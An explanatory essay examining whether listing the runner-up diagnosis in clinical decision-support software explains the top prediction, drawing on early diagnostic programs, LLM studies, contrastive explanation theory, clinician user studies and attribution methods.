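# Second-most-probable predictions and differential diagnoses as explanations in clinical decision support

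## Ranked predictions and differential diagnoses

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician information or suggestions about a particular patient to help with a decision. Some systems warn of drug interactions or remind staff of overdue tests, and others propose diagnoses. Diagnostic systems often list lower-ranked diagnoses below the top one, and designers sometimes present these as an explanation of the top-ranked diagnosis.

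*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides the field into knowledge-based systems, for which developers write explicit rules, and systems that rely on machine learning or statistical pattern recognition. In a traditional diagnostic program, the clinician enters the patient's findings and the software returns a list of possible or probable diagnoses. Sutton and colleagues thought these programs had so far been less influential than other kinds of decision support because many were inaccurate, physicians viewed them poorly, and someone had to enter the data by hand.

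A ranked list of predictions resembles a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions a clinician considers as possible causes of a patient's findings. A differential can draw attention to a serious condition that is less apparent than the obvious one, and it guides the choice of tests. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models*, add that it helps the doctor explain the diagnostic process to the patient. They want to automate it because it takes time. Clinicians revise a differential as results arrive, and they may keep an unlikely condition on it because missing that condition would be dangerous.

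### From scores to a ranked list

In an invented example, a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A model assigns a probability of 0.48 to pneumonia, 0.37 to heart failure, 0.12 to an exacerbation of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), and 0.03 to pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung).

Such numbers typically come from a classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier first computes a raw score z for every class. A formula called softmax then turns the K scores into probabilities:

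p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. Scores of 2.77, 2.51, 1.39 and 0 would produce the breathless patient's probabilities. Their exponentials are about 16.0, 12.3, 4.0 and 1.0, which add up to 33.3, so the top diagnosis has a probability of 16.0 divided by 33.3, or about 0.48. Sorting the four probabilities gives the ranked list, with heart failure as the runner-up.

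The ratio between two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. The model gives pneumonia 1.3 times the probability of heart failure because pneumonia's score is 0.26 higher. The denominator covers only the diagnoses that the designers included, so the four probabilities sum to one even if the patient is breathless from severe anaemia, which is not among them. Softmax also treats the classes as mutually exclusive, although a patient can have pneumonia and heart failure at once.

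Software can show the same computation in several ways:

| Display | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Pneumonia |
| Answer with its runner-up | Pneumonia 0.48, heart failure 0.37 |
| Full list | Pneumonia 0.48, heart failure 0.37, COPD exacerbation 0.12, pulmonary embolism 0.03 |

The single answer doesn't show that the model gives the other diagnoses a higher combined probability (0.52) than it gives pneumonia. Adding the second-most-probable diagnosis shows that heart failure is a close alternative, which matters because antibiotics treat bacterial pneumonia but not heart failure. The full list also includes pulmonary embolism, which ranks last by probability but which a clinician might well want to exclude first. Designers can also let the length of the list vary with the case, as they do with prediction sets.

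### The early diagnostic programs

Diagnosis lists are older than classifiers of this sort. In the 1970s the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers developed INTERNIST-I at the University of Pittsburgh to cover all of internal medicine. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) describe a knowledge base of more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. For each finding in a profile, the builders rated how strongly it suggests the disease, from 0 to 5, and how often patients with the disease have it, from 1 to 5. They also rated how important it is to explain each finding in any patient.

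A candidate disease gained points for the findings it could explain. It lost points for findings it did not explain and for expected findings that the patient lacked. The program then ranked the candidates by total score. The builders set the points using their judgement of the literature, and the totals did not have to sum to one.

INTERNIST-I first identified which diseases competed with the leading one. Two diseases competed if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone; otherwise the program treated them as conditions that might coexist. It settled on the leading disease only when that disease scored at least 90 points more than its nearest competitor, regardless of its absolute score. This margin was slightly larger than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease.

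When the gap was smaller, the program asked further questions. If the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it asked about evidence specific to the leading diagnosis. If two to four diagnoses were within 45 points of the top, it asked questions meant to separate their scores. When it ran out of useful questions, it printed the remaining candidates in descending order, with a note that it could not resolve the differential.

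A diagnosis's place on the list, or its absence, could still mislead users. In *Internist-I transcript*, Pople (1982) annotated a session about a jaundiced, feverish patient with a history of alcoholism. Cirrhosis was among the first candidates but disappeared after a few answers. Pople explained that it had "dropped out of sight" because its score had fallen below a threshold, not because the program had ruled it out.

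Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult published cases containing 43 major diagnoses. The program made 17 correct definitive diagnoses and ranked the correct disease first in 8 more that it left unresolved. The corresponding figures were 23 and 5 for the hospital's clinicians, and 29 and 6 for the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use and called its handling of explanation "shallow". Once it settled on a disease, it used that disease to explain every finding that matched its profile. Its elaborate ranking did not give it a sound account of causes. In one case, it attributed a patient's low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain in liver disease, when low potassium helps to bring on that condition.

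DXplain explained its diagnoses more fully. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease*, the hospital's computer scientists began work on it in 1984 and released a version with about 500 diseases in 1986. Like INTERNIST-I, it stores numbers for how often a finding occurs in a disease and how strongly the finding suggests that disease. It combines these numbers using a modified form of Bayesian logic, the rules for updating probabilities on evidence. It also stores a rating of the harm that could follow from failing to consider each disease, which a list sorted only by probability leaves out.

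The name DXplain joins "Dx", the medical shorthand for diagnosis, to "explain". According to *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025), the clinician sees a ranked list of diagnoses and can click on any entry to read which findings support it and which further findings would strengthen it. The list and the explanation are therefore separate pieces of information. Ranked lists were already common in such programs when *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* compared DXplain with the commercial programs Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 hard cases, and all four produced them.

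### Image classifiers and language models

Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples, extended such predictions to images. Zhou and colleagues mention one system that distinguishes 26 common skin conditions and another that identifies 39 diseases of the fundus, the back of the eye. A classifier with a softmax output computes a probability for every class, so the software can produce a ranked list without running the model again.

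Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate a diagnosis list as text. Feldman and colleagues prompted ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and name at least 25 diagnoses from most to least likely. This procedure doesn't attach probabilities to the entries or restrict them to a fixed set of diseases, and a second run on the same case can produce a different list. The length of the list also varies between models. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024), which used 75 published cases, GPT-3.5 listed an average of 30 diagnoses per case and GPT-4 about 15, compared with about 17 for the human discussants.

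Diagnostic programs that do not use language models can still compete with them. Feldman and colleagues tested DXplain and two language models on 36 unpublished cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis among its first 25 entries in 26 cases, ChatGPT-4 in 23 and Gemini 1.5 in 21. The differences were not statistically significant, and the language models were versions from early 2024. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, which appeared in February 2026, compared seven language models with Exomiser, an established program for rare diseases, on 5,213 case reports of genetic disease. Exomiser ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model.

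A language model does compute probabilities, but for tokens, the words and pieces of words from which it builds text. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried to turn these into a measure of support for each diagnosis. For a diagnosis d of N tokens x_1 to x_N, following a case description c, they computed

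perplexity(d | c) = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(x_i | c, x_1 … x_(i−1)) ]

A low value means that the name of the diagnosis is predictable for the model given the case description. The value also depends on how common the name is and how many tokens it has, so two names for the same disease can have different values.

They used a small separate model to apply the formula to lists that older language models had written for 392 case reports. Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3 and incorrect ones 133.3, but the score did not reliably rank the correct diagnosis above the strongest wrong one. A diagnosis can therefore rank high on a written list with only weak support in the case description, and token probabilities do not correct this. A clinician can ask the chatbot for percentages, but it generates those as text too.

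A good first answer also doesn't guarantee that the entries below it are good. In April 2026 Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported that 21 language models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. The same models did poorly when they had to propose a differential earlier in the work-up. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the evaluation ran through 2025 and used 29 standardized cases, and medical students marked the answers against a reference manual. The set of cases is small, and newer models have since come out.

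### Calibration and reliance

A displayed probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it agrees with the observed frequency. Among many patients for whom a well-calibrated model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.48, about 48% turn out to have pneumonia. Softmax does not guarantee calibration. Doubling every score for the breathless patient would leave the order of the list unchanged but make the model appear more confident, with pneumonia rising to 0.60, heart failure falling to 0.36 and pulmonary embolism falling to about 0.002.

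Clinicians can accept a model's suggestion when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance). An example of overreliance is a doctor who reads "pneumonia" on the display, prescribes antibiotics and sends home a patient with heart failure.

*To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses an apparent case of underreliance in Copenhagen, where software analyses emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests. On past calls, the software recognized more arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster. In a randomized trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not detect a significantly larger share of arrests than dispatchers without them, and they rarely acted adequately on the alerts. Distrust is one possible cause, because the software raised many false alarms and showed neither a confidence level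 nor which part of the call had triggered an alert.

In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that people may be more prone to over-rely on software that gives a single output than on software that gives a list of options, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. This distinction affects which products the agency regulates as medical devices. In a set of slides, the FDA says that software providing a prioritized list of diagnostic options can fall outside device regulation, but software providing a specific diagnostic output cannot. Under its 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that offers one option when only one is clinically appropriate, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

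FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that, to qualify for the legal exemption, software must offer options and also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images remains a device however it displays its results. For other software, a ranked list may meet the requirement for options without stating the basis for them.

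### What the runner-up adds

When a system lists "heart failure 0.37" under "pneumonia 0.48", the second line is more output from the same computation. It also expresses uncertainty, and its usefulness for that purpose depends on the model's calibration. Calling it an explanation is a stronger claim. Amann and colleagues define explainability as additional information on how a system arrives at a certain output. The second line provides little of that, because it does not identify any finding that counted for pneumonia or against heart failure. It does show the clinician which alternative came close, so the clinician can ask the narrower question of why pneumonia rather than heart failure. Philosophers call an answer to a question of that form a contrastive explanation.

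## Whether naming a rival diagnosis is an explanation

The usual names for the two parts of a contrastive question, "Why P rather than Q?", come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. P, which happened, is the fact, and Q, which did not, is the foil. The computer scientist Tim Miller adopted both terms in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation. For the breathless patient, the fact is that the model ranked pneumonia first, and the foil is that it could have ranked heart failure first.

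Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes, so understanding why something happens is different from knowing that it does. Which cause is worth giving depends on the foil, the alternative that the question contrasts with the event. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates this with the sentence "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". This is a good answer to why he drank at all, but a poor answer to why he drank water rather than tea, because tea would have dealt with his thirst too.

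Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, turned this into a requirement that an explanation of a contrast cite a cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil. In one of his examples, Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had it, the syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis but no longer explains the contrast with Jones.

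Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods in pictures. A user asks why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The answer can leave out eyes and wings, even though spiders and beetles differ in those too. Following Lipton, Miller argues that this is why contrastive explanations are often easier to give than complete ones.

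### The argument for the display

One can state the case for treating the runner-up as an explanation in three premises:

1. A clinician who asks why the software chose a diagnosis usually wants to know why it chose that diagnosis rather than a rival.
2. The rival she has in mind is the model's runner-up.
3. Naming this rival with its score shows why the first diagnosis won.

If all three premises are true, displaying the top two diagnoses with their scores explains the first diagnosis. The premise about what clinicians ask is fairly secure. The premise about the runner-up is only sometimes true, and the premise about scores is false for most of the questions a clinician is likely to have.

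### Do clinicians ask for a contrast?

According to Tim Miller, most authors in the field think every why-question has a foil, even when the speaker leaves it out. People tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and the foil is then the outcome they expected.

Doctors' own explanations often name rival diagnoses. *On the Automatic Assessment of Natural Language Expert Explanations in Medicine* (Marro, Collias and colleagues, 2023) uses 621 fictional cases from the exams that Spanish doctors sit to enter specialist training. Volunteer doctors had explained each case by giving reasons for the correct answer and against the others. This evidence is limited because the multiple-choice questions supplied the rivals, whereas a doctor at the bedside has to think of them.

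The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller discusses, reject the general claim. They hold that someone who asks a plain question such as "Why does this patient have pneumonia?" may want the whole chain of causes and have no foil in mind. They think people usually ask such questions out of curiosity and ask contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. Their objection does not refute the narrower premise that clinicians usually want a contrast, because a busy clinician who stops to query a diagnosis has probably expected a different one.

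Van Bouwel and Weber also describe contrasts across times and across cases. A clinician might ask why the software suggests pneumonia today when it suggested heart failure yesterday, or why it suggests pneumonia for this patient and heart failure for a similar one. Both questions are contrastive, but the lower-ranked diagnoses on today's list don't answer them.

### Whose rival is it?

Suppose the breathless patient has a swollen calf and has just come off a long flight, so his doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism. The model ranks embolism fourth, at 0.03. When she asks "Why pneumonia?", she means "Why pneumonia rather than embolism?", and a display of pneumonia and heart failure doesn't answer that. A good reason for choosing pneumonia over one rival may also be a weak reason for choosing it over another. A mild fever may favour pneumonia over heart failure, but it does much less to separate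 pneumonia from embolism, which can also cause one.

In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out an unstated foil. They wrote 15 short everyday scenes, each with three possible foils, and divided 200 American adults into four groups. In one scene, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group judged which foil someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" has in mind, such as "rather than turning on the air conditioning". The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

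The best predictor of the choice of foil was people's judgements of what could have happened instead, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. The participants were lay people and the three predictors were strongly correlated, so their exact order may not carry over to medicine.

This result seems to support the premise, since a runner-up is a natural candidate for what could have come first instead, but it may not carry over to clinicians and models. Besch and Gerstenberg measured people's own judgements of the alternatives, and told the group choosing foils to assume that the questioner shared their knowledge. Clinicians and models often have different information. The doctor in the example knows about the flight and the calf, but the model may not have been given either fact.

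Showing the runner-up diagnosis seems a sensible default in many cases, because a competent doctor and a good model will often have the same two leading candidates. It helps least when the doctor disagrees with the software, which is when she is most likely to want an explanation.

A longer list would include embolism, but the doctor would have to find her own foil on it, and beside it she would see only "0.03". She would learn that the model gives embolism a low probability, but not why. A longer list also can't include a diagnosis that the designers left out. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, the user points out that an octopus can have eight legs too and asks why the program did not choose that. The program answers that it only classifies arthropods. A doctor who suspects severe anaemia in the breathless patient is in the same position, because the model has no class for it.

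Designers can avoid guessing the foil by letting the clinician choose it, or they can have the software predict it, as researchers have done in experiments on reliance. A chatbot could try to infer the foil from the wording of the question, but on the available evidence this is not yet dependable. The four language models that Besch and Gerstenberg tested, all since superseded, matched people's most common choice in 5 to 12 of the 15 scenes, depending on the model.

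### Two models with the same list

Even when the runner-up is the right foil, its probability may not show why the model ranked it second. Two hypothetical image models could assign the same four probabilities to the breathless patient's chest X-ray, with one relying on the appearance of the lung tissue and the other on a mark that one of the hospital's scanners leaves in the corner of its images. Staff use that scanner on wards with many pneumonia patients, so the mark often appeared alongside the disease in the training images.

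In both models, pneumonia's raw score is 0.26 higher than heart failure's. The difference comes from different places:

| Feature of the image | Lung-tissue model | Scanner-mark model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense patch in one lung | +0.90 | 0 |
| Fluid spread through both lungs | −0.64 | 0 |
| Scanner mark | 0 | +0.26 |
| Pneumonia's lead over heart failure | +0.26 | +0.26 |

Both models therefore display pneumonia at 0.48 and heart failure at 0.37. If staff repeat the X-ray on another scanner, the lung-tissue model produces the same list, but the scanner-mark model ties the two diagnoses. The correct answer to "Why pneumonia rather than heart failure?" is thus the dense patch for the first model and the mark for the second. The display cannot give either answer, because it is identical for both models. Showing all four diagnoses would not help, because the full lists are identical too.

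Lipton asked what an explanation should include when there are several differences and some work against others, as the dense patch and the fluid do here, but he left the question open. Any method that supplies the missing reasons needs a way to choose how many to report.

One reply is that scores do make a difference to the ranking. The software sorts diagnoses by score, so pneumonia comes first because 0.48 is more than 0.37, and heart failure would have come first if its score had been higher. This correctly explains the order of the list, but the explanation has the same form for every patient and every foil. A clinician who knows that the software sorts by score already has this explanation, and she wants to know what produced the scores.

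Lipton criticized a similar shortcut, which he called the exclusion model, in which we explain a contrast by explaining the fact and then noting that it ruled out the foil. He objected that an explanation of the fact against one incompatible foil would then explain it against all of them, whereas a good explanation often fails when the foil changes. "Pneumonia scored highest" has this problem because it applies equally to every other diagnosis on the list.

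The runner-up's score can explain why the software delays a conclusion or refers a case, though not why it ranks the first diagnosis highest. INTERNIST-I, for example, did not settle on a disease while another scored nearly as high. If a user wondered why the program had asked another question, "the runner-up is only 40 points behind" was a real explanation, because the small gap caused the program to continue. The same holds for a modern system that recommends a further test or refers a case to a specialist when the top two probabilities are close.

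Clinicians can supply reasons for a diagnosis themselves, but these may not be the reasons for the model's prediction. A doctor who sees "heart failure 0.37" can look at the X-ray again for signs that separate heart failure from pneumonia, which may well improve her decision. Miller separates a justification, which shows why a decision is good, from an explanation of the process that produced it. He also argues that when software displays a chain of causes, the viewer may be able to build an explanation from it, but the software has not given her one. A bare list offers even less to build on. A doctor using the scanner-mark model might notice the dense patch, agree with the diagnosis and wrongly assume that the model had relied on the patch too.

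Displaying the second most probable diagnosis supplies a foil, the alternative in a contrastive question such as "Why this diagnosis rather than that one?" Miller observed that most of the AI research he reviewed addressed contrastive questions but did not give contrastive explanations, because it did not identify the differences between the two cases. To give a contrastive explanation, the software would also have to show what favored the first diagnosis over the second, which several methods can compute.

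In the Spanish exam explanations, doctors had to supply such reasons in words. The rules Marro and colleagues wrote to score these explanations follow the same logic as Lipton's requirement. A symptom loses a point if the competing diagnoses share it, and gains one if most patients with a rival disease have it but this patient does not, because its absence helps to rule out that disease.

### What six paediatricians wanted

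Clinicians might find a list of alternatives explanatory whether or not philosophers do. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, asked six Dutch paediatricians what they would want from a diagnostic system. They averaged 18.6 years of clinical experience and were unfamiliar with clinical decision support. All six read a fictional case of a seven-year-old girl with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and thought ADHD was the likely diagnosis.

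The researchers drew 20 kinds of information from the literature on medical explanation. The paediatricians first rated the importance of 18 of them, from 1 to 5, for explanations they might give to colleagues or parents. They then rated all 20, including the two that apply only to software, for explanations they might receive from a system. In one version the system suggested ADHD, and in the other it found no abnormality.

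Two of the 20 items closely match the distinction between a list and an explanation. One was "other diagnoses that are conceivable based on the case information". Every paediatrician rated this 4 or 5 when the system gave the explanation, whether or not the system agreed with them. The other was the reason for this diagnosis rather than another. Its median rating was above 3, so most of the group thought it mattered, but it was not among the seven items that all of them rated 4 or 5 in both versions.

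The seven unanimous items also included information supporting and contradicting the diagnosis, so they don't show that clinicians want the list more than the reasons. In interviews, the paediatricians said they valued being able to compare this evidence across several diagnoses. A clinician who has the evidence for and against each candidate can work out the contrast between them without having it stated separately.

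Schoonderwoerd and colleagues then designed 12 mock-up screens and showed them to the same six people. One screen listed the alternative diagnoses. Another let the user pick an alternative and then showed the rules that had led the system to its suggestion instead, with the patient's value beside each threshold. All six agreed that the list helped them understand how the system works, but not all of them said the same of the contrastive rules.

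This is the most direct evidence in the study that clinicians experience a list of alternatives as an explanation. But it covers only their impressions of a printed mock-up, and nobody checked whether they had understood anything correctly. A doctor could have the same impression after seeing the scanner-mark model's list. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues write that subjective ratings can only estimate an explanation's effects, and that measuring those effects requires people to use a working system.

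Six participants are enough to uncover needs that designers had overlooked, but too few to rank them. A need that all six share is unlikely to be rare, but if six randomly chosen paediatricians all rate an item as important, the true share who would do so could still be as low as about 61% (the value of p for which p⁶ = 0.05). These six all worked in one region of the Netherlands, so they were not a random sample. One person's rating could account for the gap between "other conceivable diagnoses" and "why this one and not another". Two participants left a total of ten ratings blank, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

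The case may have affected the ratings, because when everyone agrees on ADHD, nobody has a pressing reason to ask why the answer is not something else. The group also rated almost everything highly, so it is hard to tell from the ratings what they would give up on a crowded screen. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues warn against showing everything at once, citing Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) on the risk that very detailed explanations lead to overreliance.

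### How physicians exclude rivals

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet et al., 2025) compared physician-written explanations with software-generated ones. Eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a faint (syncope) or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes.

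For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis and explained it in their own words. They then rated three explanations built from templates and the output of a statistical model:

| Type | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Two features that make the diagnosis likely |
| Counterfactual | For each rival, two changes that would have made it the likely diagnosis |
| Exclusion | For each rival, two features that rule it out |

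In their own explanations, the physicians most often remarked that the case was typical of the diagnosis. Excluding other diagnoses was the second most common pattern, and listing symptoms was the third. This supports the premise that clinicians think in terms of rival diagnoses. No exam format prompted the physicians to argue this way, although the study offered them only three diagnoses to choose from.

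Yet the physicians gave the generated exclusion texts low scores. Attribution texts scored higher on comprehensibility and plausibility, even though they mentioned no rival diagnosis. For all three types, most physicians said they would not use a similar explanation with a colleague.

An example from the study suggests why. For one patient who had fainted, the exclusion text ruled out epilepsy because the brain recording lacked typical epileptic signals and the episodes had no clear trigger. It ruled out a psychogenic seizure because the patient had no known psychiatric history and no uncoordinated movements. One physician explained the same case by noting that the episodes happened only while the patient was standing or walking and that sitting down eased them. This explanation is shorter and gives a positive reason for the diagnosis, while the exclusion text cites only absent findings.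 Liedeker and colleagues note that the presence or absence of a single symptom cannot reliably settle this diagnosis.

In later interviews, the physicians complained that every case came with the same types of explanation, no matter how simple or ambiguous the case was. They also had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how certain the model was of its prediction.

The comparison between the templates was somewhat uneven. When medical experts had not marked the model's most influential features as relevant to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced them in the attribution texts with less influential features that the experts had marked. This probably made the texts more plausible to physicians, but it also made them less faithful to the model. Applied to the scanner-mark model, the same procedure would omit the mark from the explanation and give the doctor a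 medical reason that had little influence on the prediction.

None of the templates was a plain list of rival diagnoses with probabilities, so the study does not show how physicians would have rated one. Such a list would have given them the information about uncertainty that they found lacking. But it would have given no reasons for excluding any rival, and they were dissatisfied even with two reasons for each.

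## Explaining why the first diagnosis was ranked above the second

A contrastive explanation of the breathless patient's list has to give the findings that put pneumonia ahead of heart failure. Bayes' theorem offers a way to calculate how much each finding contributed. For a diagnosis D and a set of findings E, the theorem is:

P(D | E) = P(D) × P(E | D) / P(E)

P(D) is the prior probability, the share of such patients who have the disease before anyone looks at the findings. P(E | D) is how often patients with the disease have those findings. Writing the formula once for pneumonia and once for heart failure, and dividing the first by the second, removes P(E), which is the same in both:

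P(pneumonia | E) / P(heart failure | E) = [P(pneumonia) / P(heart failure)] × [P(E | pneumonia) / P(E | heart failure)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first bracket on the right is the prior odds. The second bracket becomes manageable if the findings are independent given the diagnosis. This means that among patients with the same disease, knowing that one finding is present says nothing about whether another is. The bracket then splits into one likelihood ratio for each finding, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

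log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(e_i | pneumonia) / P(e_i | heart failure)]

Each term in the sum is a weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times more likely a finding is under pneumonia than under heart failure. A positive weight favours pneumonia, a negative one favours heart failure, and zero favours neither.

### The breathless patient's findings

Suppose that pneumonia and heart failure are equally common among breathless patients at this hospital, so the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. The patient has a fever, a cough, consolidation (a dense patch) in one lung, and a raised level of natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. With invented likelihood ratios and natural logarithms, the calculation runs as follows:

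| Finding | Likelihood ratio, pneumonia to heart failure | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3 | +1.10 |
| Raised natriuretic peptide | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Consolidation in one lung | 1.73 | +0.55 |
| Cough | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 1.30 | +0.26 |

The product of 1.30 matches the ratio of the displayed probabilities, 0.48 to 0.37, and the total weight of 0.26 matches the gap between the two raw scores. The model ranked pneumonia first because the fever and the consolidation slightly outweighed the raised peptide. Knowing this, a doctor who learns that the patient's kidneys are failing, which can also raise the peptide, has a reason to give the peptide less weight and be more confident in pneumonia.

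Cough is a symptom of both diseases, and it explains nothing about the choice between them. It can still look like evidence for pneumonia if the software compares pneumonia with everything else at once. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define the weight of evidence in that way, with "not h" standing for all the other diagnoses together:

woe(h | x_i) = log [P(x_i | h) / P(x_i | not h)]

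In a simple example, pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism are the only possible diagnoses and are equally common. A cough occurs in 80% of patients with pneumonia, 80% of those with heart failure and 40% of those with embolism. Among patients without pneumonia, 60% have a cough, so the cough has a weight of log(0.8/0.6), or +0.29, for pneumonia. It has the same weight for heart failure. A display that lists the evidence for pneumonia will include the cough, and a doctor has to notice that it has the same weight in the list for heart failure to see that it doesn't explain why heart failure came second.

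The explanation also needs a line for the prior odds. If heart failure were twice as common as pneumonia at this hospital, the prior would contribute −0.69 and the total would be −0.43. Heart failure would then rank first for a patient with the same findings, and a list of findings alone could not explain the change.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Laboratories can measure two related forms of natriuretic peptide, which tend to rise and fall together. A model that treated them as independent would count −1.39 twice, making heart failure about three times as probable as pneumonia, even though the two results are really one piece of evidence. The table would still show accurately how the model reached its ranking, and in this case it would help a doctor spot the mistake.

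Because P(E) cancels, the comparison doesn't depend on which other diagnoses are on the list, so the result is the same whether or not the designers included severe anaemia. It also doesn't indicate that both candidates may be wrong.

### Comparing two scores in a trained model

A neural network usually has no table of likelihood ratios, but feature attribution can provide something similar by dividing the model's output into contributions from parts of its input. To explain why the first diagnosis ranked above the second, the software has to apply feature attribution to the difference between their raw scores rather than to the first score alone.

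The calculation is exact for a linear model, in which each score is a weighted sum of the inputs x_j plus a constant b:

z_1 − z_2 = Σ (w_1j − w_2j) × x_j + (b_1 − b_2)

The software subtracts the two weights for each input and multiplies the result by the input's value to get its contribution. An input that raises both scores equally, as the cough does, has a contribution of zero. Contributions calculated this way separated the lung-tissue model from the scanner-mark model.

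Deep networks are not linear, so attribution methods have to change the input and record what happens to the output. The result depends on how they change the input. Suppose that pneumonia leads heart failure by 0.6 when the input includes both a fever and a dense patch, by 0.1 with either alone, and by 0 with neither. Removing the fever cuts the lead by 0.5, and so does removing the patch. Attributing to each feature the drop caused by its removal therefore gives a total of 1.0, which is more than the whole lead. SHAP, a widely used method, averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. The fever adds 0.1 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so its share is 0.3. The patch's share is also 0.3, and the two add up to the full lead of 0.6.

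That division is fair by SHAP's definition, but a doctor could misread it. Neither finding contributed 0.3 in any version of the case that the software tried. The model's output depended on the combination of the two findings, which a list with one number per finding doesn't show.

### The smallest change that reverses the order

Another approach looks for a similar patient for whom the model would have put the foil first. Battefeld, Liedeker and colleagues wrote in *ASCODI* (2024) that these counterfactual explanations are widely used outside medical imaging because they resemble the way people explain things. The software tries changes to the input and reports the smallest one that moves the foil above the first diagnosis. The software needs a foil chosen in advance because a search for any change in the top diagnosis might end at COPD, which the doctor didn't ask about.

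With the four findings above, withholding one at a time gives these results:

| Finding withheld | Remaining odds, pneumonia to heart failure | First diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.43 | Heart failure |
| Raised natriuretic peptide | 5.19 | Pneumonia |
| Consolidation in one lung | 0.75 | Heart failure |
| Cough | 1.30 | Pneumonia |

Withholding either the fever or the consolidation reverses the order. The consolidation requires the smaller shift, so a search for the smallest change would produce the explanation that, without the consolidation, the model would have ranked heart failure first. This explanation is true and easy to understand, but it cites the weaker of the two findings that favoured pneumonia, because that finding was only just strong enough to change the order. It also omits the peptide, the strongest evidence in the case, because the peptide favoured heart failure.

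A change must also be medically possible for a doctor to learn anything from it. Altering a few scattered pixels may reverse an image classifier's ranking without making a visible difference. *More than skin deep* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2024) describes a technique for examining classifiers for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Generative AI produces realistic variations of a skin image that change the classifier's prediction, and dermatologists describe what differs between them. Their descriptions can reveal that a classifier responds to something irrelevant, such as the scanner mark. The technique requires many images and many hours of expert work, so it is better suited to auditing a model than to explaining a prediction for one patient.

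Rules offer a third form of contrast. The software can proceed in these steps:

1. It collects or generates cases that resemble the patient's.
2. It runs the model on each case and records whether the chosen foil or the first diagnosis comes out ahead.
3. It trains a small decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests, to predict that result.
4. It finds the branch that contains the patient and the nearest branch where the foil wins.
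5. It reports the tests on which the two branches differ.

For the breathless patient, the rule might be that the model ranks pneumonia above heart failure when a feverish patient has consolidation in one lung, and below it when the consolidation is missing. A counterfactual describes one altered patient, but a rule covers a group of similar patients, so the doctor can use the rule to predict how the model will rank the two diagnoses in other patients like this one. However, the tree is a second model that approximates the first. If the two agree on only 80% of nearby cases, the rule will sometimes give a reason that the diagnostic model did not use, so a display should show how often they agree.

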